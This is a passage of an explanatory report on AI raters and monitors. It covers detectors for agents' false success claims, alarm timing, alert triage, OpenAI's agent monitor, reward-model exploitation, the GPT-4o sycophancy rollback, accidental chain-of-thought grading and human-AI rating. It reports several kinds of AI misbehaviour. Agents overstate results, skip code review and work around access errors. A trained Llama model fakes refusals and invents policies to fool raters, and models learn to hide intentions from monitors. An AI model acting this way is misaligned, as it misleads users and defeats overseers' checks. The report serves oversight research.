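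Adjusting for this removes only part of the detector's lead. In a sample with 7% false claims, an AI rater with the same error rates would catch the same 13% by flagging about 8% of sessions instead of 10%. The detector would still catch roughly three to seven times as many. The AI raters also had lower AUROCs, at most 0.64 compared with about 0.83 for the detector on new tasks. They tended to believe agents that sounded confident, even when told to check for specific signs of failure.

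Advani identified false claims partly from phrases in the agent's last message, which the detector could also read. This overlap probably doesn't explain the detector's success, because it did nearly as well without that message, and a similar detector worked on a second benchmark whose labels didn't depend on wording. A bigger practical problem is that detectors trained on airline sessions had an AUROC of only about 0.7 on shop sessions, and vice versa. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised one detector to between 0.79 and 0.83.

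Collecting those examples is feasible for false claims of success, which are fairly common, but much harder for behaviour that almost never happens. Training on easier examples may not be a good substitute. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 153,581 examples of known misbehaviour, but it improved mainly on similar cases and did not improve reliably on new kinds.

Even in Advani's test, half the detector's alerts were false when it flagged 10% of sessions. If false claims occurred in one session in a thousand and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 1.3% of its alerts would be real. The detector takes about a millisecond per session, compared with four seconds for an AI rater, so it could be run on every session and used to select which ones a slower, more careful rater should examine.

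### When does the alarm go off?

A monitor meant to prevent harm has to identify the right session in time to intervene. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors read a session only after it has finished, so they can find a hijacked agent but can't stop it from sending money or data.

Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In the earlier phishing example, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14. The window opens at message 25, when the agent starts preparing to send the email, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that might have been innocent, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop the agent sending the data.

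Timing was much harder than detection when users split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Within the 10% false alarm budget, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of these sessions at some point, but their first alarm fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of them. For the monitor with the highest AUROC, 0.960, the figure was 17%. Timing was easier with hijacked agents, where the best monitor's first alarm fell inside the window in 95% of sessions, even though the window was typically only two messages long.

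Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. Many came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Allowing alarms up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. An early alarm can still prevent the harm, so scoring it as a failure is arguably too strict. But a reviewer who opens the session may find nothing wrong yet and dismiss the alert.

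Early alarms also go off in sessions that would have turned out fine. The researchers made versions of the harmful sessions in which the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful action. Even monitors told to judge the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these refusals on most models, far above the 10% budget. In one design, the monitor gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10.

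The exact timing figures deserve some caution. In the sessions with split-up requests, an AI rater decided where each window opened. When a different model marked 40 sessions again, it chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. The researchers also picked the best threshold after seeing the results. Fixing it in advance lowered the share of well-timed alarms by about 12 percentage points on average for one of the main models.

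### The people who read the alerts

Human reviewers usually check the alerts, and their time is limited. If each alert takes five minutes, reviewing the example rater's 10,080 alerts would take one person 840 hours, or more than 100 working days, to find 90 bad sessions. A monitor with the same recall and a false alarm rate of 0.09% would produce 180 alerts, which two people could review in a day.

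Checking alerts in stages is a common way to reduce the load. Suppose a second rater with the same error rates checks every alert from the running rater, and its mistakes are independent of the first rater's. It keeps 81 real alerts and 999 false ones, so precision rises from 0.9% to 7.5%. A third such rater keeps 73 real alerts and 100 false ones, for a precision of 42%. People then have to read only 173 alerts, but the three stages together miss 27 of the 100 bad sessions, up from 10 with the first rater alone.

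The benefit is smaller if the raters make the same mistakes. For example, every AI rater may find a system administrator deleting old files suspicious, so the second and third stages would pass on the first stage's false alarm. However, raters who share mistakes also lose fewer real cases than raters who make different ones, because the bad sessions that the later raters would miss are often ones the first has already missed.

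Reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer who dismissed all of the running rater's alerts unread would be right 99.1% of the time. In the research agenda discussed earlier, AISI expects attention to be a particular problem in this kind of work. If tired reviewers overlook one real alert in five, they catch only 72 of the 90 bad sessions that the monitor flagged, and testing the monitor alone wouldn't reveal the loss. A developer could measure the loss by adding known bad sessions to the queue, although planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

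Ordinary experiments may overstate how well people can monitor for rare events. The human annotators in *PreAct-Bench* had an average F1 of 0.907, well above most of the AI raters. But half of the cases they saw were bad, which is very different from seeing one real case among 111 false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* also excluded annotators who scored below 0.3.

### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how few alerts a company may choose to act on. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company had monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's private reasoning and tool use. It assigns each suspicious session a category and severity level within 30 minutes of the session ending, and people investigate the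 alerts.

About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff had provoked the agents as a test. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If there were 20 million sessions in total, 0.005% of them triggered moderate alerts. The false alarm rate at that level can't have been much higher, so it was about 2,000 times lower than the rate allowed in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark. Reviewers would have had about seven of these alerts a day.

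The low number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported, plus others that might have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and those incidents may be the easiest to detect. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI described the test as easier than real use in several respects. The company acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic.

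Staff would have to read a very large random sample of unflagged sessions to learn how many bad ones the monitor missed. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, the true share of bad sessions among the unflagged ones could still be as high as 0.1%. Out of 20 million sessions, that would be 20,000 missed cases, twenty times the number of moderate alerts.

The monitor can be useful even when its miss rate is unknown. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before giving up and following the rules. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the workarounds and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent. Finding the problem took one alert and didn't require knowing how many similar cases the monitor had missed.

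### Catching a case or counting cases

Someone who only wants to find an example of misbehaviour should look where it is most likely. *Hodoscope* (2026) does this by comparing the actions of one group of agents with those of others and showing a reviewer the most distinctive ones first. On three test collections, the reviewer reached a confirmed problem within the first four actions, after reading the equivalent of less than 5% of an average transcript. But because the method picks unusual actions, the share of problems among them does not measure how common problems are overall.

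Estimating how often misbehaviour occurs requires a sample that represents all sessions and a rater whose error rate is low compared with the frequency being measured. In 2026, researchers used an AI rater to look for two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. They found severe cases of agents weakening or skipping checks on their own work, for example by merging code without the required review, in 1.9% of the sessions from a public collection, and severe cases of agents overstating what they had achieved in 1.8%.

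With 8,600 sessions, chance would shift a figure like 1.9% by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The rater's mistakes could shift it much more. If the rater wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions and missed 10% of bad ones, the true rate would be about 1.0%. If it raised no false alarms but missed half the bad sessions, the true rate would be 3.8%. The researchers had a second AI model argue against every severe verdict to reduce false alarms, but this can't find cases that the first rater missed.

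The estimate also depends on whose sessions are in the sample. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of skipped checks, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit rules about review. Many other sessions had no review process to skip, so the rate among sessions that did have one would be higher than 1.9%. That rate might be more useful to a company that relies on code review.

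A calibration set can in principle correct a frequency estimate, as it can an evaluation score, but rare cases are hard to collect. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tried to measure its automated scanner's recall, the share of real problems it caught. A random sample would have contained very few problems, so the researchers aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They still struggled to find the 100 confirmed problems they wanted, and their recall estimates had wide confidence intervals.

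In the running example, it is hard to estimate how many bad sessions the rater missed by checking a sample of the sessions it didn't flag. Suppose people check 500 of the rater's 10,080 alerts and 500 of the 89,920 unflagged sessions. They should find four or five bad sessions among the alerts, enough for a rough estimate of the 90 that the rater caught. Among the unflagged sessions, they will most likely find none, which would suggest that the rater missed nothing. But if they find one, it stands for about 180 sessions, and the estimated total triples from about 90 to 270. The true total is 100. Because the rater missed only ten bad sessions, people would have to check about 9,000 unflagged sessions to expect to find one.

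## What goes wrong when one signal serves several purposes?

Good raters are expensive to build, so developers will want to use the same one for training, evaluation and monitoring. But a rater that works well for one use may add little in another. Once a model has been trained against a rater, the rater's judgments are also weaker evidence about that model.

### Why a much better checker added only 0.8 points

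Math-Verify is a popular rule-based checker for maths answers. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to do the same job on a wider range of questions. On its test set, Math-Verify was right 66% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version of xVerify was right 97.5% of the time. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that, as a source of rewards, xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

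Much of the difference in accuracy comes from questions that don't suit Math-Verify, such as multiple-choice and classification questions, where it accepted almost none of the right answers. On maths alone, Math-Verify scored 86.7% and xVerify 96.4%. The F1 scores for maths imply that Math-Verify rejected between a quarter and a third of right answers but accepted fewer than one in 20 wrong ones. That makes its J about 0.7, compared with about 0.93 for xVerify. If the errors were random, training with Math-Verify would take about a third more steps than training with xVerify to reach the same point.

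The real handicap may be smaller, because a model can learn to avoid this kind of error. Gupta and Joshi note that models learned to add the answer box that Math-Verify looks for. A fixed test set can't show this, because its answers came from models that were not adapting to the checker.

A better verifier helps more when answers are harder to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes an experiment that trained a small Qwen model on two datasets with three verifiers. Using a strong AI verifier mattered much more on the dataset with harder-to-check answers. Huang and colleagues found that rejecting correct answers also holds a model back more as it gets stronger. In an experiment by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the best validation reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter AI verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

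### Why a less accurate checklist trained better models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a case where training with the less accurate rater often produced the better model. For each user request, the researchers had a language model write a list of yes-or-no requirements, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?" A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored each response on every requirement, with help from small programs where code could check the requirement. The researchers used the combined scores to pick the better of two responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer it. They repeated the process using scores from two specialised reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

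The table compares the raters' accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench with the trained models' results. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give win rates against versions of GPT-4, as judged by an AI rater.

| Rater used in training | RewardBench (reasoning) | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
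| None (original model) | – | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 98.1 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 97.3 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklist | 88.5 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist produced the best model for following instructions, and the only one that improved on every test. But the model trained with Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval, so the better rater for training depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

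The checklist made the difference, because the same 72-billion-parameter model did worse as a rater without one. Without the checklist, it gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of gibberish in several languages. Skywork, by contrast, gave very different scores to two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense", 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist rater gave them 97.3 and 96.6.

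RewardBench doesn't penalise such exaggerated gaps, because it counts only which response gets the higher score. But the researchers used the size of the gap to select training data, keeping the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most. A rater that exaggerates trivial differences will therefore fill the training data with pairs that differ only trivially. This may explain part of the result, though the researchers didn't test it separately.

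In early trials, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, which met many of the checklist's requirements. The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

### How training uses up a rater's evidence

In the citation example, a chatbot learned to add invented citations because its rater accepted any sentence that had one. Suppose the developer has that rater, Rater A, and two others, and each accepts 10% of false sentences before training. Rater B accepts half of the false sentences with citations and a few without. Rater C ignores citations and makes its mistakes at random. The developer trains the chatbot against Rater A for 30 rounds, after which 65% of the chatbot's sentences are true and nearly every false one has a citation.

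| Rater | False sentences accepted before training | False sentences accepted after training | Score for the trained chatbot (truth: 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, used in training | 10% | 100% | 97% |
| B, shares half of A's blind spot | 10% | 50% | 76% |
| C, unrelated mistakes | 10% | 10% | 62% |

Training against Rater A has also made Rater B less reliable, even though the developer never used Rater B. Correcting the scores with the error rates from before training gives the correct figure, 65%, for Rater C but about 83% for Rater B. For Rater A it gives 109%, which is impossible and so at least shows that something is wrong. If used as monitors, Rater B would miss half of the false sentences and Rater A would miss all of them.

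### The model that fooled the standard

A held-out rater is one that developers keep out of training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a held-out rater can fail the same way Rater B did. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They had it score a large set of responses from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. These smaller models supplied the rewards for training three other models.

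Some of the small raters gave a score directly. Models trained with these raters soon earned nearly the maximum score from them, but their scores from gpt-oss, the standard, eventually fell, which revealed the problem. Other raters reasoned before scoring, which they had learned by copying gpt-oss's written reasoning. Models trained with these raters improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then their scores from both the training rater and gpt-oss rose sharply.

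The researchers found out why by reading the outputs. In one example, a user asked a trained Llama model for 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a marker that seemed to end the response, praised its refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The team read more than 100 examples, and the model used this strategy consistently. The instructions to gpt-oss already contained rules against such tricks, and rewriting the instructions several times to address this one didn't help.

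The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a rater that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5. A version trained with a rater that compared pairs of responses also did well on difficult general prompts, scoring 86.2%, compared with 86.8% for OpenAI's o3. This version inserted extra requirements into its answer, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own and mark the other response down for not meeting them.

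The small raters' accuracy did not predict which ones would lead to this. The table shows how well each agreed with gpt-oss beforehand, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Rater used in training | Agreement with the standard | Did the standard expose the exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct scores with a rubric | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the standard | 85.9 | No |
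| 8B, reasoning copied from the standard | 89.3 | No |

The small raters probably picked up more of gpt-oss's blind spots by copying its reasoning. They may also have been good enough to resist simpler tricks, so that only tricks that also fool gpt-oss still worked. Either way, a developer who builds a training rater from the evaluation rater is likely to lose the evaluation rater's independence. The effect on Arena-Hard was weaker for the other two models the team trained. Both raters that Llama fooled came from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether another developer's model would have caught the trick.

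### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

The best-known case from a real product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

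The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which doesn't reflect how a person's relationship with the chatbot develops over time.

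The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, but none of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence that users were better off.

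Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, gave the only warning. Some said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the good numbers over their impressions and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

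OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its accounts don't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. In those accounts, OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing is wrong with it. If that happens with most updates, ignoring the testers was a more reasonable mistake than it looks. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

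### Accidentally grading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer, which gives monitors more to read. *CoT Monitoring* describes OpenAI tests in which a monitor that read an agent's reasoning was much better at catching cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. In 2025, OpenAI also showed that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

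OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading this reasoning in training. In 2026, OpenAI found through a new automated check that it had accidentally broken the policy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear decline in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning (monitorability), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

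Redwood Research, an outside safety group, saw a draft and published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, OpenAI compared the scores that AI graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no measurable difference. OpenAI's measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on that measure, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

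The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was a possible rare but important effect. The affected grader rated 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model wrote that it wanted power in one in 1,000 of those, and the grader marked it down each time, this would affect only 15 in every million training attempts. That is too few to change the average scores, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that training had suppressed this kind of evidence.

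OpenAI's comparison of graders was inconclusive because graders that never saw the reasoning also disagreed with one another when their prompts differed slightly, which could easily mask a 1% effect. The review estimates that in a training run of ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), even an effect that small could have touched up to 1.5 billion of them. In separate OpenAI experiments, similar or greater pressure did not change several features of a model's reasoning, but rare admissions of bad goals might respond differently.

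Similar accidents have happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the reward. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training.

Avoiding such accidents may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. According to the review of OpenAI's post, rewarding a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, and new models may pick up bad habits from training on older models' outputs. Either could have a larger effect than a small amount of accidental grading.

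### Should the best raters be used in training?

One view is that developers should reserve some raters for evaluation and monitoring. A model has less opportunity to learn how to deceive a rater whose ratings are never used to train it, so the developer still has a way to find out if the model goes wrong. OpenAI's policy on written reasoning applies the same logic to a source of information instead of a particular rater.

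The opposing view is that oversight improves a model only if it affects training. If a developer trains with a weak rater and saves the strong one for other uses, the model will misbehave more often, and the strong rater will catch problems that it could have prevented.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose an untrained model takes 1,000 bad actions in a given period. The developer has a strong rater that misses 10% of them and a weak one that misses 30%, and the two make independent mistakes. If training eliminates every kind of bad action that its rater catches, the results are as follows:

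| Used in training | Kept for monitoring | Bad actions left | Bad actions that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | 30 | 30 |
| Strong rater | Weak rater | 100 | 30 |
| Weak rater | Strong rater | 300 | 30 |

Every row has the same number of unnoticed bad actions, and using both raters in training leaves the fewest bad actions in total. Under these assumptions, it is wasteful to keep one rater out of training.

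Now suppose training eliminates only 90% of the bad actions that its raters catch and teaches the model to hide the other 10% from those raters.

| Used in training | Kept for monitoring | Bad actions left | Bad actions that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | 127 | 127 |
| Strong rater | Weak rater | 190 | 57 |
| Weak rater | Strong rater | 370 | 37 |

Using both raters still leaves the fewest bad actions, but nobody notices any of them. Keeping the strong rater back leaves 370, almost three times as many, but the monitor catches 90% of them and misses 37. The better choice depends on whether catching a bad action is enough to prevent the harm. The 37 missed actions matter most if the monitor can stop an agent before it deletes a database, for example, but all 370 matter if the harm has already happened by the time anyone reads the alert.

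Keeping a rater back also helps less if whatever fools the weak rater fools the strong one too, as happened with gpt-oss. The number of unnoticed bad actions in the last row then rises from 37 to 100.

### Held-out raters, audits and limited selection

A compromise is to train with most of the available raters and hold out one that is as different from them as possible. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a different name and a larger model aren't enough. It should help if the held-out rater comes from another developer, is given different information, or wasn't used to build the training raters. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that had no information about the training rater and flagged all six runs in which a model had exploited its rater, but they don't report how many honest runs it flagged.

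Changing what a rater reads can restore some of its independence. In another study in the survey, a model was trained against a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that much of the improvement came from wording. This test takes little effort, but it won't reveal a mistake that survives rephrasing, such as an invented fact.

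Occasional audits can give better judgments than any rater that has to score every output. In the experiments with planted errors, the trusted checks were part of training. Unlike a perfect verifier, human experts have blind spots, so rewarding a model based on their verdicts would gradually teach it what they overlook. To keep an audit independent, the developer has to use it only to decide whether something is wrong, then fix the cause without rewarding the model for passing.

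An audit's size should depend on how rare the target behaviour is. Reading a single output would have exposed the Llama model's fake refusals. Rare behaviour, such as the cases a monitor misses, can take thousands of outputs to find.

Developers can also use a held-out rater to choose between finished models, which puts far less pressure on the rater than training does. Liu and colleagues' training runs used over a million ratings each, while choosing between 20 models takes only 20 overall scores. Selection also can't create new ways to fool the rater, since it only picks from models that training has already produced.

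Selecting models with a held-out rater can still favour a deceptive one, and the size of the risk depends on how the developer selects. Suppose that out of every 100 models a developer might train, the rater would pass 30 that are safe and 5 that have learned to hide their misbehaviour from it, and would reject the other 65. If the developer releases the first model that passes, the chance that it is deceptive is one in seven, however many attempts that takes. If the developer instead trains 20 models and releases the one with the fewest alerts, and the deceptive models are the best at avoiding alerts, the chance rises to 64%. Using the held-out rater as a pass/fail test is therefore safer than using it to pick the highest-scoring model.

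## How far can humans and AI together produce better ratings?

Held-out raters, audits and trusted checks all require a good rater, and on many tasks neither people nor AI are good enough alone. Because people and AI often make different mistakes, combining them could produce better ratings than either. One study found a clear gain on a single fact-checking task, but two later studies with more varied tasks found almost none.

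### How two raters can beat one

In the usual form of hybridization, an AI rates every item and gives a confidence for each rating. Where its confidence is above a chosen threshold, its rating stands. The other items go to people, whose ratings replace the AI's. The effect on accuracy is

gain over AI alone = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − AI's accuracy on those items)

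Suppose the AI is the rater in the running example, which is right 90% of the time, and people are right 80% of the time on any kind of item. The AI is unsure about 15% of items, and these contain half of its mistakes. It is right on two thirds of them, so sending them to people raises overall accuracy by 2 points (15% × (80% − 67%)). If the AI's confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, it would be right on 90% of the items it was unsure about, and sending them to people would lower overall accuracy by 1.5 points.

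Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define the "opportunity" as the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong, and the "risk" as the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong. In the example, if people and the AI make mistakes independently, the opportunity is 8% and the risk is 18%. Someone who always knew which of them to trust could reach 98% accuracy. If people were wrong on every item the AI got wrong, the opportunity would be zero, and no way of choosing between them could beat the AI.

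In rater assistance, the person sees the AI's work before giving the final rating. The assisted person is more accurate than the AI only if they correct more mistakes than they add. Someone who always copies the AI's verdict is as accurate as the AI but takes longer. So assistance also depends on people and the AI making different mistakes, but seeing the AI's work can make their mistakes more alike.

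### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

The clearest success comes from Jain and colleagues, who studied 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

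The human raters were 475 people recruited online, with no special skill in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about five or six ratings per sentence raised their accuracy to 80.6%, still well below the AI's 87.7%.

The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using the human ratings for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The formula gives the same gain of about 1.6 points (15% of the sentences times a 10.8-point lead).

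That gain amounts to about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, and they did not test it on separate data, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 still worked well when people rated the sentences again later, but that later test used the same sentences and AI verdicts.

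### Why showing the verdict backfired

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's output and compared their accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. The figures in the table are for individual raters, and the 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
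| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. This is over-reliance: trusting the AI even where they would have done better without it. The overall improvement in the last row was small enough to be due to chance. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, but less.

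Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Evidence lets people reach their own conclusion, and a quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A verdict is easier to copy without checking, and about four in ten of the AI's verdicts on these sentences were wrong. Over-reliance persisted even when people were warned that the AI could be mistaken, and when their pay was doubled if they were right at least 80% of the time.

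The researchers also tried a simple debate, in which people saw one AI argument for "Accurate" and another for "Inaccurate". This avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, even when the AI's own verdict was right. The AI hadn't been trained to argue both sides. People also had to read twice as much text as in any other version, so many may have ignored it.

Finally, the researchers collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take a majority vote again. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Humans and AI together made about 30% fewer mistakes than the AI alone.

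The last two points may not be due entirely to the evidence, because this round was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, practised raters working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their unassisted majority ratings with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 90.5% when they were shown evidence. On the doubtful sentences, showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

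Practised raters had probably become better at finding the evidence themselves, so the AI's searches saved them effort but added little information, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. The study did not test this explanation, but the result means that a developer has to keep measuring whether assistance helps, because an assistant that improves new raters' work in the first week could be making it worse a few months later.

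### Why the gain almost disappeared on other tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried the same approach on 1,886 items from nine collections. The tasks included answering exam questions, looking up facts, understanding long texts and spotting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people took part, none recruited for expertise. After dropping one collection that the AI had almost mastered, the researchers used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds and tested them on the other 952.

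The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four items, better than the AI alone. The study was much too small to establish a gain of that size. The researchers estimated that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting one, barely above the 5% false-positive rate of a standard test.

On 8.9% of items, the AI was wrong and people were right, so always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The combination achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to where it needed help. On the three deception collections, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

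People were also less useful on the items the AI was unsure about than they had been at DeepMind. Among the 122 test items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, the human majority was right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Some of these items needed knowledge that few people have. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, people got 12.5% right and the AI 19.3%. By contrast, someone with a search engine can often check a single sentence from a chatbot in a few minutes.

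The most similar task in the May study supports this explanation. On questions that people could answer by searching the web, combining the ratings raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This 1.6-point gain matches the one in the DeepMind study, but it came from only about three of 180 questions.

Shi and colleagues followed this with a larger study in October 2026, gathering 35,613 ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items came from eight collections related to AI safety, including unsafe plans, deceptive conversations and biased answers. The researchers chose tasks on which AI still made many mistakes, so humans may have more room to improve on AI ratings here than on ordinary tasks.

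| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI wrong, people right | – | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Change from choosing between them | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

The first two columns show the change from the AI alone. The −0.3 is an average over 260 combinations of task, AI, confidence measure and type of human rating, each compared with whichever of the two raters was better on that task. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer might not know in advance which rater is better. But the researchers also picked the best rule for choosing between raters after seeing the test results, which should have made combining them look more effective than it is.

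The study still supports the idea that human raters can improve on AI ratings alone. Human mistakes correlated at 0.41 with an AI's, compared with 0.60 between the two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better rating from a person and one of these models would therefore beat always choosing the better rating from the two models, but it is difficult to know when the person is right.

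### Assistance can remove the corrections people would have made

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. They appeared in random order, without the AI's confidence, to discourage people from simply taking its top answer. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

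Overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help. The equivalent drop with Gemini's help was from 36.2% to 21.8%. People became more accurate on the items that the AI got right, where their judgment is least useful to a hybrid system. In one collection of deceptive conversations, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time.

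The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers couldn't show that they had assigned people to conditions at random. On two collections, the assistants couldn't search the web, but the AI raters used for comparison could. This may help explain why people with the list of answers did 26 points worse on one set of factual questions.

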